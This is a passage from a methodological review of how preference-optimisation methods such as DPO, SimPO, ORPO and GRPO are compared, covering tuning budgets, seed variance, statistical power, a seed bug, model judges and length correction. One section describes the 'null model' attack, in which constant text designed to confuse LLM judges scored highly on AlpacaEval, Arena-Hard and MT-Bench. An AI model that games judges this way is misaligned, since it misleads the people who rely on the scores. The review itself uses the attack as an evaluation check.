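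On this account, the type of loss matters only at intermediate difficulty, because the model has capacity for both jobs when the task is easy and can do neither well when it is very hard. Gorbatovski and colleagues found this pattern in networks of one to eight hidden units on artificial data, averaged over 1,000 runs. All the losses did equally well when the data had no prompt-level shifts. With shifts, pairwise losses did clearly better in networks of three units, but not in networks with more than four.

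This makes the explanation plausible, but nobody measured the difficulty of the real tasks beforehand. The team classed summarisation with the 3-billion-parameter model as easy and UltraFeedback with the same model as hard, and in both cases the methods had scored about the same as each other. A stronger test would be to predict the size of the gap between methods for a new model and dataset before training. The explanation also covers only fixed sets of preference pairs, not methods that collect new preferences during training.

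### Twenty variants with one setting each

Li chose to test more methods and repeat runs rather than try more settings per method. Li compared DPO with 19 variants on a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, using preference pairs made from the model's own answers to GSM8K training problems. Each method ran with five seeds, for 100 runs in total.

DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K, ORPO averaged 53.9% (p = 0.013), and a variant called DPOP averaged 53.6% (p = 0.019). Neither lead over DPO counted as significant because Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With 19 comparisons, the threshold was 0.0026. The correction guards against false positives, but with five seeds a real lead of four points can easily miss so strict a threshold. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, averaging 38.2%, which was 11.5 points lower.

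Li concludes that changing the loss brings negligible gains and that developers can safely use ordinary DPO. The sweep did not tune each method separately. Li writes that each variant used its published default settings, and doubts that tuning alone would change the conclusion.

For SimPO, that description appears to be wrong. The paper lists a $\beta$ of 0.1, the same as DPO's, while Meng and colleagues recommend at least 2.0. The listed margin $\gamma$ of 0.5 is within their range of 0.5 to 1.5. Unless the sweep used a $\beta$ that the paper doesn't list, SimPO ran with one twentieth of the recommended minimum.

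A single pair shows what this changes. SimPO's loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta d - \gamma),$$

where $d$ is the preferred answer's average log-probability per token minus the rejected answer's. Suppose the averages are −1.0 and −1.2, so that $d$ is 0.2, and let $\gamma$ be 0.5. With a $\beta$ of 2.5, $\beta d$ is also 0.5, so the preferred answer has exactly the lead that the margin asks for, and the loss is 0.69. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the loss is 0.96, and $d$ would have to reach 5 to meet the margin. The preferred answer's tokens would then be about 150 times as probable as the rejected answer's, on a geometric average, compared with 1.2 times when $\beta$ is 2.5.

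The setting also changes which pairs have the most influence on training. The pull on $d$ is the slope of the loss, $\beta\,(1-\sigma(\beta d-\gamma))$:

| Lead per token, $d$ | Pull with $\beta = 0.1$ | Pull with $\beta = 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 (wrong order) | 0.065 | 2.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.062 | 1.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.060 | 0.30 |

With a $\beta$ of 2.5, a pair in the wrong order gets eight times as much weight in the gradient as one that the model already separates well. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, it gets only 8% more, so training keeps widening the gap in pairs that are already well separated. The near equality of the numbers in the 0.1 column matters more than their small size, because Li's optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels out the overall scale of the loss. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes the same effect, calling $\beta$ an implicit filter on training examples. According to its analysis, the effect of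 $\gamma$ depends on the dataset, which makes it hard to tune the two settings together.

### Why the results for SimPO conflict

SimPO matched or slightly beat DPO on Llama 3.1 8B but was far behind it in Li's sweep. Li's low $\beta$ of 0.1 is an obvious possible cause. Gorbatovski and colleagues' math experiments used the same Qwen family, and SimPO did best there with a $\beta$ of 20, or 200 times Li's value. That was the highest value they tried, so the optimum may be higher. They also tried 0.1, but never with a margin larger than $\beta$, while Li's margin was five times $\beta$.

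Still, $\beta$ probably isn't the whole explanation. Even with its best setting, SimPO scored lower than DPO on GSM8K, with 78.9% against 83.0% at 7 billion parameters and 85.9% against 87.3% at 14 billion. It had the lowest math average of the four main pairwise methods at both sizes. SimPO therefore seems to suit this math training less well than it suits chat. A $\beta$ of 0.1 doesn't always hurt, either, because SimPO came first with that setting when Li trained a 7-billion-parameter model. Li also started from models that already followed instructions, while the other team started from pretrained models and did the SFT itself.

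The setting most likely caused much of the 11.5-point deficit and the task some of the rest, but neither study measured how much each contributed. A test could run SimPO in Li's set-up with the 11 values of $\beta$ that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried on math, using five seeds for each. At 14 minutes per run on one GPU, this would take about 13 hours and cost around $40 at Li's estimate of $3 an hour. Until someone runs that test, the sweep supports only the claim that SimPO with these settings did worse than DPO on this model and task.

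Using the real defaults might not have been enough either. Across Gorbatovski and colleagues' six set-ups, the best $\beta$ for SimPO was 0.5 for summarisation, 1 or 2 for chat and 20 for math. Meng and colleagues based their recommended range on chat experiments, and a developer training on math would have no reason to know that it might be too low.

### Seventeen algorithms with equal grids

Spangher and colleagues tried to solve the budget problem by giving every algorithm a search of the same size. For each algorithm, they tested three values of each of three hyperparameters, for a total of 27 combinations. Two of the hyperparameters were always the learning rate and the weight of the KL penalty, and the third depended on the algorithm. They chose the settings after long conversations with the methods' inventors, whose guidance is usually missing when teams re-tune other people's methods.

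The study covers 17 algorithms by the abstract's count, although the table of win rates has 18. All training started from Gemma models of 2 billion parameters. One task was to summarise Reddit posts, with either a learned reward model or a reward based on word overlap and length, and the other used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The whole project took more than 3,500 runs. For the final comparison, a larger model judged each trained model's answers to 200 prompts against those of the SFT model. Some of its win rates were:

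| Algorithm | Summaries | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

Spangher and colleagues name IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N cloning as their consistent top performers. REINFORCE is an older, simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO is a relative of PPO that compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, and best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several answers. IPO was not a consistent top performer, since it barely beat the SFT model on the helpfulness and harmlessness data. The study did not include SimPO, so it can't help explain the conflicting results.

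The ranking also needs care because DPO here was an online version that collected new preferences during training, a different procedure from the DPO that Li and Gorbatovski and colleagues tested. The comparison used 200 prompts and a judge that the team rated as 70% accurate, so gaps of a few points between algorithms are weak evidence that one is better.

Equal numbers of trials don't guarantee equally good tuning. The third PPO hyperparameter in the search was temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are during training. The search left out other PPO settings, such as the clipping range $\epsilon$. A grid over three settings is thorough for a method with only three important ones but partial for a method with eight. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating on one algorithm might have improved its result.

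The ranges also seem to have been too narrow. Most algorithms did best with a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, the lowest in the grid, so a lower rate might have been better. Others did best with $5\times10^{-7}$, which isn't in the published grid. That grid also accounts for fewer than half of the 3,500 runs. Some of the search evidently went beyond what the paper describes, which makes it hard to judge whether every algorithm was tuned equally.

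Spangher and colleagues conclude that low learning rates and temperatures work best and that careful tuning is essential. But they publish only the best combination for each algorithm in each set-up, so a reader can't tell whether GRPO did well with most of its 27 combinations or with just one.

### Scores at every tuning budget

To settle these disputes, a study would have to show how good each method gets as the number of trials grows. A curve of this kind needs no extra training if the researchers have kept the result of every trial. Put the $N$ scores from a method's search in order, from $v_1$, the lowest, to $v_N$, the highest. If a developer tries $n$ settings drawn at random from the same search, allowing repeats, the expected best score is

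$$E_n = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right].$$

The bracket is the probability that the $i$-th score turns out to be the best of the $n$.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that method A scores 60 with one setting in ten and 50 with the rest, while method B scores 55 with every setting. The formula gives $60 - 10 \times 0.9^n$ for A.

| Trials | Method A | Method B |
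|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0 | 55.0 |
| 3 | 52.7 | 55.0 |
| 7 | 55.2 | 55.0 |
| 20 | 58.8 | 55.0 |

B is better for a developer who can run up to six trials, and A is better with seven or more. A study that tries one setting per method would usually favour B, while a comparison of best results would favour A. Both findings would be correct, though they might seem to contradict each other. ORPO's results on Llama 3.1 8B look somewhat like method A's, since its best setting ranked first but the results from its three best settings varied more than any other method's.

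The curves depend on the search range. The AdamW experiment by Dahl and colleagues showed that widening the range can make the same algorithm look worse at a budget of 20 trials. Researchers need to publish the range and explain how they chose it, ideally using advice from the method's inventors rather than earlier runs on the same test. They should choose settings on validation data and report the chosen model's score on separate test data, or the curve will keep rising through luck alone. If one method uses more compute per run, the horizontal axis should show compute instead of trials.

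For the Llama models, Gorbatovski and colleagues plot the AlpacaEval score of every run in their grid. The plots show that methods with a reference model, such as DPO and IPO, are generally less likely to collapse at a bad hyperparameter setting, although their best scores are no higher. This difference matters to a developer with a small budget, but a table of best results would not show it.

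## Whether the differences exceed random variation

Even after a fair search, one method's lead over another may be due to chance. Scores vary between training runs, and a single run per method can't show by how much. The choice of test questions and the random sampling of the model's answers also add chance error. A study has to measure each of these three sources of variation differently.

### Training runs, test questions and sampled answers

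The seed can set the order of the training examples, the starting values of newly added weights, or the answers that the model writes during training. If the scores of $n$ runs have a standard deviation of $s$, their mean has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$.

A benchmark contains only $N$ of the questions its makers could have asked. Let $p_i$ be a trained model's chance of answering question $i$ correctly, and let $s_q$ be the standard deviation of these chances across questions. If the model always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding), each $p_i$ is 0 or 1, and $s_q$ equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's overall score.

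If the model instead samples its answers at random, the score also depends on which answers it happens to give. The error then depends on $k$, the number of answers per question, and on $v$, the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which can't exceed 0.25.

| Source of error | Standard error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | $s/\sqrt{n}$ | 1.0 point for five runs with a standard deviation of 2.27 |
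| Test questions | $s_q/\sqrt{N}$ | 1.4 points for a greedy score of 50% on GSM8K's 1,319 questions |
| Sampled answers | $\sqrt{v/(Nk)}$ | at most 1.4 points for 123 questions with 10 answers each |

Many papers report only an error bar over test questions, which is calculated from a single trained model and doesn't measure how much retraining would change the score. The 1.4 points for GSM8K would be the same whether retraining moved the score by 0.1 points or by 10. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports an error of ±3.4 points from the choice of 1,000 test questions, and roughly twice as much variation between training runs.

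A paper may report results for several seeds without training any model more than once. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preference methods on math with five random seeds, but the seeds control only how the trained models sample their answers. The new method's gains over DPO are therefore unlikely to be due to chance in sampling, but they could still be due to chance in training. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of seed, using three training seeds in one experiment and three evaluation seeds in another.

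Changing the training seed may not capture all the variation either. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model that operates websites, varying the seed and the sample of training data. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance in success rates. On the hardest of three tasks, the data sample accounted for 48%, and much of the rest was variation between runs with the same data and seed. A claim that X beats DPO on new preference data of the same kind therefore needs runs on several samples of data as well as several seeds.

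### What five seeds can detect

The power of a study is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If two methods have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of runs per method needed to detect a true difference $\Delta$ is roughly

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

At the 5% significance level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, and for 80% power $z_\beta$ is 0.84. With $n = 5$, as in Li's sweep of DPO variants, the minimum detectable difference is about 1.8 standard deviations. But the formula assumes that the researcher knows $\sigma$. If the researcher has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same few runs, an exact calculation for the t-test gives 2.0. Li's Bonferroni threshold for 19 comparisons, 0.0026, raises the minimum to 3.4.

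Li states that five seeds give 80% power to detect differences of 0.8 standard deviations, or 1.0 point. DPO's scores in the sweep had a standard deviation of 2.27 points, so even a difference of 0.8 standard deviations would be 1.8 points.

| | Standard deviations | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Li's stated minimum | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Minimum at the 5% level | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Minimum after correction for 19 tests | 3.4 | 7.8 |

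The power to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations is about 20% at the 5% level and 2% after the correction. Reaching 80% power would take 26 runs per method without the correction and about 50 with it.

ORPO's lead of 4.12 points over DPO is smaller than both calculated minimums. If that were the true lead and both methods varied as much as DPO did, the corrected test would detect it in fewer than one in five such sweeps. ORPO's scores varied much less than DPO's, with a standard deviation of 0.60, so its lead has an uncorrected p-value of 0.013 and a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 6.9 points. Correcting for 19 comparisons widens the interval to about −2 to 10 points.

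Testing 19 variants against DPO requires a correction for multiple comparisons. If all 19 were equal to DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 62%. The tests here aren't independent, because they share DPO's five runs. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive, which suits a paper meant to identify a winner.

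A developer looking for methods worth a second test could use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. At a 10% limit, the fourth-smallest p-value in the sweep, 0.0204, falls below its threshold of $4 \times 0.10/19$, or 0.0211, so ORPO and DPOP would pass as better than DPO, and AlphaPO and SimPO as worse. At 5%, only SimPO's deficit passes. The finding that no variant beats DPO therefore depends partly on how strictly the analyst guards against false positives.

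### Testing for equality

A non-significant difference means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. To show that two methods are practically equal, a researcher needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter. One test checks whether the data rule out X being worse than DPO by the margin or more, and another checks whether they rule out X being better by that much. If both succeed at the 5% level, the methods count as equivalent. This is the same as the 90% confidence interval for the difference lying entirely within the margin on both sides.

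The variant with the average closest to DPO's in Li's sweep replaces the logistic loss with a hinge loss. It averaged 49.87% to DPO's 49.76%, with a standard deviation of 2.43. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.43^2 + 2.27^2}{5}} = 1.49,$$

and the 90% interval is $0.11 \pm 1.86 \times 1.49$, or −2.7 to 2.9 points. The two methods pass an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points but fail with a margin of 2, even though their averages are almost the same. Showing that they are within 1 point of each other would take about 89 runs per method, assuming they really are equal.

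Li's advice to use ordinary DPO is sensible for a developer who wants a simple default. But the sweep doesn't support Li's conclusion that changing the loss makes a difference of only about a point, because ORPO's uncorrected interval reaches almost 7 points.

### The seed bug

Li discovered after running many of the experiments that changing the seed had not changed the training. The code used the PyTorch library's DistributedSampler, which sets the order of the training examples and uses seed 0 unless given another, and Li's code never set one. Each run also started from the same pretrained weights, and nothing else in SFT or offline preference training varied, so the repeated runs were identical. For example, DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds. The reinforcement learning runs did vary, because the model sampled new answers during training.

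After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters, using three seeds for each. The methods ranked in the same order as before, but DPO's average fell to 49.08% and SimPO's fell from 43.44% to 38.67%. At 3 billion parameters, Li retrained DPO twice, with scores of 16.45% and 12.43%, and the other methods once each. Li reports a standard deviation of 2.0 points for the two DPO runs, calculated by dividing by the number of runs. The usual formula for a sample divides by one fewer and gives 2.8 points. For DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, using the sample formula raises the standard deviation from 0.61 to 0.75 points.

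Li describes no such reruns for the 7-billion-parameter models. The table for these models still lists standard deviations of 0.0 for DPO and SimPO, but these reflect one distinct result for each method, not perfect stability. SimPO's 2-point lead there comes from comparing two runs.

The results of the 20-method sweep are harder to interpret. According to Li, 12 of the methods ended training with identical losses across all five seeds because of the same bug. Yet the table of scores gives every method a non-zero spread, from 0.60 to 5.13 points. Identical training runs would produce the same model, which should get the same score each time under greedy decoding. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The losses and scores might come from different sets of runs, or the evaluation might not have been fully repeatable.

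If the variation came only from the evaluation, each of those 12 methods would in effect have one training run tested five times, and the p-values would not account for variation from retraining. DPO's spread of 2.27 in the sweep is also three times its spread of 0.75 in the corrected runs, although with so few runs that could be chance. Li has released the raw evaluation outputs, so someone could check whether each method's five models gave the same answers.

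### A spread of 4.4 points and one of 0.5

Two studies from 2026 report very different seed variation in models of similar size. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used SFT to train a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. They ran one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than every effect of data or training procedure they had measured.

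*Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to solve programming problems, and compared rewards based on different sets of tests. It repeated three of these set-ups with three seeds each. The standard deviations of the overall pass rate across seeds were about 0.5 points or less at 32 billion parameters, and about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion.

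| | Greek reasoning | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Training | SFT of a small set of added weights | Reinforcement learning on the model's own weights |
| Answers per question | One, by greedy decoding | Ten, sampled at random |
| Score | Average over math, common sense and logic | Share of programs that pass all tests |
| Standard deviation between seeds | 4.4 points | About 0.5 points or less |

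The choice of score probably explains much of the gap. The worst Greek run scored 35.6 on logic, while the other two scored 56.2 and 54.0. If the three subjects count equally, logic accounts for about 6.5 of the 7.6 points by which that run fell short of the other two. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trace such swings to a change in how the model labels statements. In one case, a new seed cut the share of true statements that the model labelled true from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its results on false and undecidable statements stayed the same. The worst Greek run also left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two.

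The programming study also has noisy measures. On the hard problems, the share of programs that gave wrong answers or crashed had a standard deviation of up to 3.3 percentage points.

Averaging the scores of ten sampled answers to each question also gives a steadier result than greedy decoding. If retraining slightly changes the probabilities a model assigns to a right and a wrong answer, its greedy answer can switch from wrong to right, but the average over ten samples will usually change much less.

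The training differs as well. The Greek study used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Some of the added weights start at random values, so the seed changed those values as well as the order of the data. The Greek model is also a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos leave open whether this increases the variation. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

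Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The Greek study's standard deviation of 4.4 has a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. The programming study has nine runs at 32 billion parameters, and if its three set-ups have the same true standard deviation, the upper limit for that standard deviation is about 1.1. The two studies seem to have different levels of noise, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

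Noise levels can differ within a single study. In *PRIOR* (2026), two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model received different SFT and then the same reinforcement learning. Over three seeds, one averaged 69.58% with a standard deviation of 0.19, and the other 67.47% with 1.08. The second version's spread was 3.36 on one of the five benchmarks. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that DPO generally reduced sensitivity to the seed. Researchers therefore can't safely use another study's noise level or assume that two methods have the same one.

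High noise also weakens claims that something has no effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model on 15,607 examples chosen for the structure of their reasoning and another on the same number chosen at random. The models scored 69.5 and 69.0, respectively, and the paper concludes that data selection does nothing. But with a standard deviation of 4.4 per run, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 6.2. The 95% interval therefore extends about 12 points in each direction, so the experiment could miss a large effect of selection.

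An effect smaller than the gap between seeds can still be real if enough runs support it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained six models only on examples with reasoning, and these averaged 73.6. Nine others had a second phase with ordinary conversations and averaged 66.7. There are 5,005 ways to divide 15 models into groups of six and nine, and only about four give a gap that large, for a p-value of 0.0008. But the models were also trained on different versions of the dataset, and comparing only models trained on the same version leaves 16 possible arrangements and a p-value of 0.125. The effect is plausible, but confirming it would require a new experiment with the versions balanced between the groups.

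### Picking the best result

Choosing the best of several variants after seeing their scores adds the same bias as reporting the best of many settings. Suppose 19 variants were all exactly as good as DPO and each had five runs with DPO's spread of 2.27. Each average would have a standard error of 1.0, and we would expect the highest average to be about 1.9 points above the true value. This bias may explain some of ORPO's 4.12-point lead.

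Researchers can introduce the same bias by testing many checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and reporting the best. The bias is smaller than for separate runs because neighbouring checkpoints have similar scores. It distorts the comparison most when researchers use the best checkpoint for the new method but the last checkpoint for the baseline.

Zheng and colleagues show how to check whether selection has inflated a gain. They searched for the best group of five models on one set of programming problems. With 250 attempts per problem spread across the group, it solved 3.3% more than the best single model. They treated that gain as a best case because they had selected and tested the group on the same problems. They then tested groups selected this way on newer problems, where the groups beat the best single model only with enough attempts. For another comparison, they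 averaged the last four checkpoints of each run to avoid choosing one.

Selection is especially risky with small tests. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when the test grew from 36 examples to 500. For a score near 50%, the standard error from sampling questions is 8.3 percentage points with 36 examples and 2.2 with 500.

### Paired comparisons

A study can reduce noise without extra training by comparing two models question by question. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong add nothing to the difference between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that X alone is right on 10% of GSM8K's questions and DPO alone is right on 7%. X leads by 3 points. The standard error is

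$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10+0.07-0.03^2}{1319}},$$

or 1.1 points, while treating the scores as if they came from separate tests would give about 1.9. This removes some of the error from the choice of questions but leaves the variation between training runs.

Researchers can also pair runs that share a seed and therefore see the data in the same order. Li's corrected runs at 1.5 billion parameters allow this calculation:

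| Seed | DPO | IPO | IPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 49.58 | 52.54 | 2.96 |
| 123 | 49.43 | 52.16 | 2.73 |
| 456 | 48.22 | 52.01 | 3.79 |

IPO's average lead is 3.2 points. Pairing the runs by seed lowers the standard error from 0.46 to 0.32, because both methods did worst with the third seed. The paired 95% interval is 1.8 to 4.5, with a p-value of 0.01. In the larger sweep, IPO's lead of 2.6 points had a p-value of 0.06 and counted as no difference. The corrected runs, however, are evidence that IPO beats DPO with these settings, although there are only three pairs and DPO might do better with a different learning rate or $\beta$.

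Pairing by seed doesn't always make a comparison more precise. SimPO had its best result with the seed that gave DPO its worst, so pairing raises the standard deviation of the difference from 2.3 to 2.9. Researchers should decide whether to pair before they see the scores, because otherwise they could pick whichever analysis favours their method.

When many variants share one baseline, extra baseline runs are also worthwhile. If all methods were equally noisy, dividing Li's 100 runs into 24 for DPO and four for each of the 19 variants would have made the standard error of each comparison with DPO 15% smaller.

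### Runs needed for a claim of 1, 3 or 6 points

The table shows how many training runs each method needs for 80% power at the 5% significance level in a single unpaired comparison. The standard deviation is the spread between individual runs, not the standard error of their mean.

| Standard deviation between runs | 1 point | 3 points | 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (programming, 32B) | 6 | 2 | 2 |
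| 1.0 (programming, 7B, at the high end) | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| 2.27 (DPO in Li's sweep) | 82 | 11 | 4 |
| 4.4 (Greek reasoning, 35B) | 305 | 35 | 10 |

Correcting for 19 comparisons would nearly double the larger numbers in the table.

These calculations assume that scores form a single bell-shaped cluster. In one of Sahu and Pandey's tasks, most runs succeeded but about 30% largely failed. A set of three runs would include no such failure about a third of the time, which would make the spread look too small. When runs split into two groups like this, a paper should report every run's score and how often training fails, because an average would describe neither group.

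Testing for a 1-point difference between two methods is affordable with small models. With a standard deviation of 2.27 points, it takes 164 runs. At about 20 minutes per run on one GPU, that costs roughly $160 at Li's prices. If DPO's true standard deviation is 0.75 points, as in the corrected runs, and the other method's is no larger, 10 runs per method would be enough. Large models need far more compute. One of Zheng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter runs used 256 GPUs for about 44 hours, so even with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the 12 runs needed would take about 135,000 GPU-hours.

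## Whether different papers measure the same outcome

Two papers' scores can appear under the same name in a results table but measure different things. More runs make each score more precise, but they don't make the two comparable. MT-Bench, for example, is a set of 80 two-part conversations in which a model judge rates answers from 1 to 10. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports only the score for the first part. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) counts both parts, but its judge rates the second answer without seeing the first exchange.

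### Opponents and judges

The size of a gain depends on the opponent, even if the models and the judge stay the same. Suppose DPO wins 15% of comparisons with a strong opponent and method X wins 20%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, X would win 58.6% against a weaker opponent that DPO beats half the time, so X's lead would grow from 5 points to 8.6. Arena-Hard uses an older version of GPT-4 as the opponent than AlpacaEval 2 does, so a 5-point lead on one test isn't equivalent to a 5-point lead on the other.

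The choice of judge matters at least as much. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) scored five models with three judges. Claude 3 Opus led Mistral Large by 7.7 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, by 15.1 when Claude 3 Opus was, and by 2.0 when Mistral Large was. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order, which is reassuring for models this far apart. But many of the published gaps between DPO variants are much smaller than the 13-point difference between judges. If two papers used different judges, subtracting DPO's score won't remove the judge's influence.

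A newer judge isn't necessarily better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no reliable improvement between successive releases of the MiniMax models as judges, and no judge came first on all of its datasets. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the top three judges on all three benchmarks. *Pinned and Still Unstable* reports that even the same version of a judge can give different verdicts on the same answers.

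*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends having a new judge score a fixed set of old answers before relying on it. If the new judge is uniformly harsher or more lenient, researchers can correct for that. If it ranks some answers in a different order, no correction will recover the old scores, so researchers have to rescore everything. If it can't tell the answers apart, they should withhold its scores.

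### The length correction in AlpacaEval 2

Model judges tend to prefer longer answers. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024, a Mistral model trained with DPO had a raw win rate of 34.9%, compared with 15.8% for a 2023 version of GPT-4. The Mistral entry used the best of 16 answers to each question, and its answers were more than twice as long as GPT-4's. After correction for length, the Mistral model's win rate was 30.0% and GPT-4's was 30.2%.

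The correction asks how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the opponent's. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model $m$, opponent $b$ and question $x$, the predicted chance of a win is

$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh(\Delta/s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{question}}\Big).$$

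$\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function flattens out, so an enormous difference counts only slightly more than a large one. The regression estimates the question's difficulty, $\gamma_x$, once from all the models on the leaderboard. It estimates the other terms separately for each model, so a new entry doesn't change older scores. The corrected win rate is the average of the predictions over all 805 questions with the length term set to zero.

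In an invented example with one question, the model and question terms add up to −0.4, $\phi_m$ is 1, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. The length term is then 0.76, and the predicted chance of a win is 59%. Without the length term, the chance is 40%.

In a real case, Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed and compared the results with its own standard answers.

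| Instruction to GPT-4 Turbo | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Be detailed | 64.3% | 51.6% |

The correction shrinks the range from 41 points to 10. The concise answers still lose 8 points, perhaps because some left out something useful or because the correction is incomplete.

The length correction may also take away part of a real gain if a training method improves answers by adding details that people need. And if a method's answers are nearly always longer than the opponent's, the regression has few answers of equal length to fit and has to extrapolate. The main evidence for the correction is that it raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. That comparison covered 38 models and had a p-value of 0.07.

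Papers should report both the raw and the corrected score. *Pinned and Still Unstable* used raw win rates to re-examine published comparisons, checked the results with two length adjustments, and flagged one as confounded by length.

### High scores for constant answers

In 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant text in reply to every question. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 86.5%, while the best verified model at the time had 57.5%. The correction raised the null model's win rate from 76.9% because its text was short. The null model also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

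The text worked because the team had designed it to confuse the judge about what it was comparing. Constant texts that contained only self-praise won less than 1% of the time. The result therefore gives no reason to think that ordinary DPO or SimPO models reach their scores this way. But it does mean that a high win rate alone doesn't prove a model's answers are useful, particularly if someone has optimised the model against the judge.

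Some later evaluations have stronger safeguards, although not necessarily in response to this attack. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) kept test questions hidden, added a benchmark that the competitors didn't know about, and scored some tests by fixed rules instead of a judge's opinion. Hidden questions alone wouldn't have stopped the null model, because its makers developed the text on other questions. Submitting a null model as a control is an easy extra check. If it scores well, the evaluation needs fixing before anyone uses it to compare training methods.

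### Math scores under one protocol

Tests with checkable answers need no judge, but their scores still depend on how the test is run. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared how developers had tested their models on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. The DeepSeek-R1 team sampled 64 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.6, with a limit of 32,768 tokens each. The Oat-Zero team generated one answer per problem at a temperature of 0, with a limit of 3,000 tokens.

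These choices can affect scores more than the training method does. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, a setting that excludes improbable tokens, moved them by up to 8. One model scored 22.2% with one software package and 17.7% with another, but some of that gap could be chance because there were only three runs with each. The rules for extracting an answer can have an even larger effect, as they did in Li's GSM8K tests.

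Scores also varied when only the evaluation seed changed. Hochlehnert and colleagues report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but none in their final results is above 9. On AIME'24, one problem is worth 3.3 points. They also ran the same models on five computing clusters and found differences of up to 8 points. These differences may overstate the effect of hardware, because if single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, the best and worst of five ten-run averages will differ by about 4 points by chance alone.

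They then retested published models with the same software and type of GPU, using each model's best sampling settings and a suitable prompt format. They used ten seeds on the small tests and three on the larger ones. The models below all come from DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, and the last four had further reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (starting model) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 52.4 |
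| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 53.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 53.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 56.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 55.5 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15%, which disappeared here. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved reliably. As support, their main chart shows that the gains of recent methods lie within the range of the starting model's single runs, but that test is too strict for averages of ten runs. FastCuRL leads by 7.6 points on AIME'24 and by 4.7 on AIME'25, which appeared a year later. Both leads have a standard error of about 2, so FastCuRL probably improved too. STILL-3 led by 6.0 points on the older test and only 1.7 on the newer one.

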